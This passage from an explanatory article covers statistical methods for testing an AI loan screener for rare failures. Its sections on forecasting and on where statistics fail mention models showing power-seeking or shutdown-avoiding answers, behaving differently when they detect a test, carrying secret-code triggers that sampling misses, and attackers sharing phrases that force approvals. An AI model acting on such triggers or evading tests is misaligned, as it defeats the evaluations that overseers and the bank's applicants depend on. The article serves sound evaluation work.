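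This limit applies to the average error rate over all real applications. The screener could still fail every time on a rare kind of application that makes up 0.05% of the total. A bank with a million applications a year could also see hundreds of errors without exceeding the limit.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, calculate that it takes about 4.6 million tests without a failure to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses.

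The tests also have to be independent, so 30 rewrites of each of 100 applications don't count as 3,000 tests. The tester also has to recognize errors, and Hamlet and Taylor note that large-scale random testing is impractical without an automatic way to judge the results. If the tester uses another model as the judge and it misses a fifth of serious errors, the limit rises from one in 1,000 to one in 800. A judge may do much worse on subtle errors, such as rejections caused by casual writing.

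### Random tests or targeted tests?

Random sampling spends most of its tests on ordinary inputs. In partition testing, the tester divides the inputs into groups and decides how many tests each group gets. Hamlet and Taylor compare the two methods by their chance of finding at least one failure:

random testing: 1 − (1 − θ)^*n*

partition testing: 1 − (1 − θ₁)^*n*₁ × … × (1 − θ*ₖ*)^*nₖ*

Here θ is the overall failure rate, and each of the *k* groups has its own failure rate and number of tests.

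Suppose all of the screener's failures occur in one tenth of applications, where it fails 5% of the time. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%. With 100 tests, the results are:

| How the tester divides the tests | Tests in the failing tenth | Chance of finding a failure |
|---|---|---|
| At random | About 10 | 39% |
| In exact proportion to each group's size | 10 | 40% |
| Half in the failing tenth | 50 | 92% |
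| Half in a wrongly chosen tenth | About 6 | 24% |

Putting half the tests in one tenth of the inputs beats random testing only if the tester has more than about a 22% chance of picking the right tenth. A blind pick would be right 10% of the time, which gives an average 31% chance of finding a failure, lower than with random testing.

Dividing the tests in proportion to each group's share of real use is a safe default because it is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. The gain is often as small as in the table. Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, showed that partition testing (dividing tests among groups) and random testing are equally good when every group has the same failure rate. Gutjahr (1999) replied that such comparisons treat the failure rates as known, which favors random testing. When the rates are uncertain,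 as they usually are, partition testing does better than the earlier work suggested.

In Hamlet and Taylor's simulations, partition testing had a clear advantage only when extra tests went where failures were likely. Dividing the inputs just to cover every feature helped little. They recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on parts of a program that have failed before or that worry their programmers. A loan officer's suspicions could guide the bank's tests in the same way.

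Uneven testing distorts the overall failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. If 50 tests in the suspicious tenth of real applications produce two failures and 50 tests elsewhere produce none, the raw rate is 2%. Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of real applications gives 4% × 0.1 + 0% × 0.9, or 0.4%.

### How many kinds of failure remain unseen?

Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied their methods to fuzzing, where a program tests software with huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. A species can be any kind of behavior that the tester can recognize, such as a particular path through the code. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input will reveal a new species is

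*f*₁ / *n*

where *n* is the number of inputs so far and *f*₁ is the number of species that have appeared exactly once. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably others about as rare that haven't appeared yet.

In one example, Böhme fuzzed an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance of a new path on the next input was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it was about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crashes, and any crash would have counted as a new species, so these figures are estimated upper limits on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

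The number of unseen species is harder to estimate. Böhme used a formula called Chao1, which adds about *f*₁² / (2*f*₂) to the number of species already seen, where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. This gave a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours but only about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392. The estimates call for caution partly because the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, so it isn't sampling at random. Böhme also points out that they apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate.

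The bank's tester could sort 500 wrongly decided applications by their apparent cause. If 15 causes appear only once, Good–Turing suggests that about 3% of future errors will have a cause that isn't on the list. That 3% could come from one cause or a hundred. The estimate is also rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a mathematical guarantee that, at 95% confidence, the estimate is within 23 percentage points of the truth for 500 examples and within 2.3 points for 50,000. The guarantee holds for any distribution of causes, so the usual error may be much smaller.

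A more serious difficulty is that the tester has to recognize a new cause when it appears. If nobody suspects that formality matters, the tester may blame high debt when the model rejects a casually written application, and the list will look more complete than it is.

The estimate also depends on how finely the tester divides the causes. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) show this in *Blind-Spot Mass* with data from wearable motion sensors. They split 14 activities, such as walking, by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which produced 78 categories. Each split increased the share of data in categories with few examples. With even finer divisions, about 95% of the data fell in categories with fewer than five examples.

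### Comparing two discovery runs

Capture–recapture, another method from ecology, uses the overlap between two searches to estimate how many things both have missed. Suppose one discovery run finds 12 relevant variables and another finds 10, with six in common. The first run found six of the second run's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all the variables. Since it found 12, the total should be about 12 / 0.6, or 20. In general,

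estimated total = (found by run 1 × found by run 2) / found by both

The two runs have found 16 different variables between them, so about four remain to be found. This estimate is very uncertain because the numbers are so small. An adjusted formula that *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses to count infections gives a total of 19.4 variables, with a 95% interval that extends up to about 25.

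The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and that every variable is equally easy to find. Suppose there are 40 variables, but 20 of them never vary in either run's inputs. If the first run finds 60% of the other 20 and the second finds 50%, we would expect them to find 12 and 10 variables, with six in common, as before. The estimate is still 20, and the results contain no evidence of the 20 that never varied.

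An estimate based on the overlap between two runs can be too low even if every variable has some chance of being found. Suppose two independent runs each have a 90% chance of finding each of 10 easy variables and a 10% chance of finding each of 30 hard ones. On average, each run finds 12 variables, and 8.4 of them, mostly easy ones, are found by both. The estimate is then 12 × 12 / 8.4, or about 17, although there are 40 variables.

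Experience with software confirms this. Researchers began using capture–recapture for software inspections in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004). The method estimates the total number of defects by comparing those that different inspectors find. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* checked these estimates against the actual number of defects and found that they tended to be too low, especially with fewer than four inspectors.

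Two runs of the same program that use the same language model to propose variables will probably miss many of the same ones. It would be better to compare different sources, such as a model's proposals, units from a sparse autoencoder and a list from loan officers. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources, because a researcher needs a third to check whether the first two are independent.

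Missed matches raise the estimate. If one run reports "casual tone" and the other "contractions", the tester may count one variable as two. With five matches instead of six, the estimated total rises from 20 to 24. False discoveries also raise it, since two runs seldom make the same one. The tester should therefore confirm the variables and match them carefully before using the formula.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

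Even if a test produces no failures, it can show how close the model came to one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the researchers used this to predict what would happen with many more inputs than they had tested. For each test input, they measured the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior. They converted it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and used the ten highest scores to fit a straight line:

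log *S*(ψ) ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

Here *S*(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect a roughly straight line at the high end. Extending that line gives a forecast for rarer inputs.

For example, suppose the bank tests 1,000 applications for some unwanted response. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can draw the line through two points instead of ten:

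| How rare the application is | Chance of the unwanted response | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from 2024, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by much more. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had a larger average error and gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line.

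They also forecast how different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model) would affect a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was five percentage points, but it was 14 points when no prompt in the test set had raised the chance of the misaligned answer above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The method didn't require a list of which prompt properties mattered.

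Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring the probability of any harmful answer requires many samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured the probability of any harmful answer with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. They altered the target model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then corrected for the change. If an answer is 100 times as likely from the altered model, it counts for a hundredth as much. This method requires access to the model's weights.

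Running each input only once can miss many harmful answers. In one study, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once, without random sampling. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer. Rewording a question can also change the risk. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the chance of a harmful answer to one question rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings.

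Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded questions to forecast the worst case among the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. This was a fairly easy test because the larger set was only about twice the size of the smaller one, and the random split would usually have put versions of the same question in both.

A harder test gave worse results. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested.

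One reason they give is that the test set may lack a rare kind of input. If one application in 10,000 is in all capitals, a test of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none. The line then describes only the other applications, and the screener may behave very differently on the missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This greatly reduced the errors in their experiments, but they trained only small models, and the training needs a large set of inputs that includes the rare kinds.

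### When the statistics fail

All these estimates apply only to the kind of inputs the tester sampled. Suppose the screener fails on every application that contains emoji, and 0.01% of applications do. A sample of 3,000 random tests has a 74% chance of showing no failures, and that result would put the upper limit on the failure rate at one in 1,000. If the bank then launches a phone app and the share of applications with emoji rises to 5%, the failure rate will be 50 times that limit. Even if the inputs don't change, the estimates can be wrong if the screener detects the test and behaves differently.

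Attackers can make a rare failure common. If a certain phrase always gets an application approved, its past frequency no longer predicts how often it will appear once someone discovers and shares it. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's responses. The bank can search for such phrases with automated red-teaming, but even if the search finds none, a different attacker still might.

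Some triggers are too rare to find by sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers behaviors with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. By the rule of three, showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. Forecasting may not help either if the trigger is a secret code, because the model could behave normally on inputs that contain almost the right code, leaving no warning signs in the test results to extrapolate from.

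### Dividing 20,000 model calls

Suppose the bank can afford to run the screener 20,000 times. A reasonable division would be:

| Stage | Calls | How the tester uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 6,000 | One run on each of 6,000 real applications |
| Discovery | 2,000 | Ten runs on each of 100 puzzling applications, plus 1,000 new letters from a search program |
| Screening | 4,000 | A factorial experiment with 16 candidate variables: 32 combinations, 125 applications each |
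| Confirmation | 8,000 | 1,000 counterfactual pairs for each of four variables, made from unused applications |

If the random sample contains no serious errors, the tester can be 95% confident that the rate of serious errors is below one in 2,000. Running 6,000 applications once each is better for this purpose than running 600 ten times each, because each new application brings new properties that nobody has named.

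A program can also start looking for unknown variables in the same 6,000 decisions. A property that occurs in 1% of applications will appear about 60 times. If it lowers approval by 35 points, the drop will be more than five times its standard error (assuming approval near 50%), so the program could find it even while comparing many properties. A property that occurs in 0.1% of applications will appear only about six times, and the same drop would be less than twice its standard error, which the program couldn't distinguish from chance.

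Repeated runs help the tester decide whether a puzzling decision was a fluke. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines how to choose which inputs to repeat. It ranks prompts by how likely they are to have a hidden failure, using the results of a few initial runs and the similarities between prompts.

In the screening experiment, each estimated effect has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The tester can keep any variable whose estimated effect is larger than 3.2 points in either direction. A variable with a true effect of five points has about an 88% chance of passing. If none of the 16 candidates had any effect, about one would still pass by chance, so the tester needs a confirmation stage.

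Confirmation gets the most calls because small effects require many pairs. It has to use new applications to avoid circular analysis. With four variables, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. If the two versions get different decisions in a fifth of pairs, a test of 1,000 pairs has about an 85% chance of detecting a five-point effect. A five-point effect that discovery finds then has about a 75% chance of passing both screening and confirmation.

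The tester can adjust this plan as results come in. If most of the causes found so far have appeared only once, the tester should probably use more calls for discovery, and could free up 2,000 by confirming three variables instead of four. More random sampling would help less. Doubling it to 12,000 calls would take most of the calls set aside for confirmation and only lower the upper limit on the rate of serious errors from one in 2,000 to one in 4,000.
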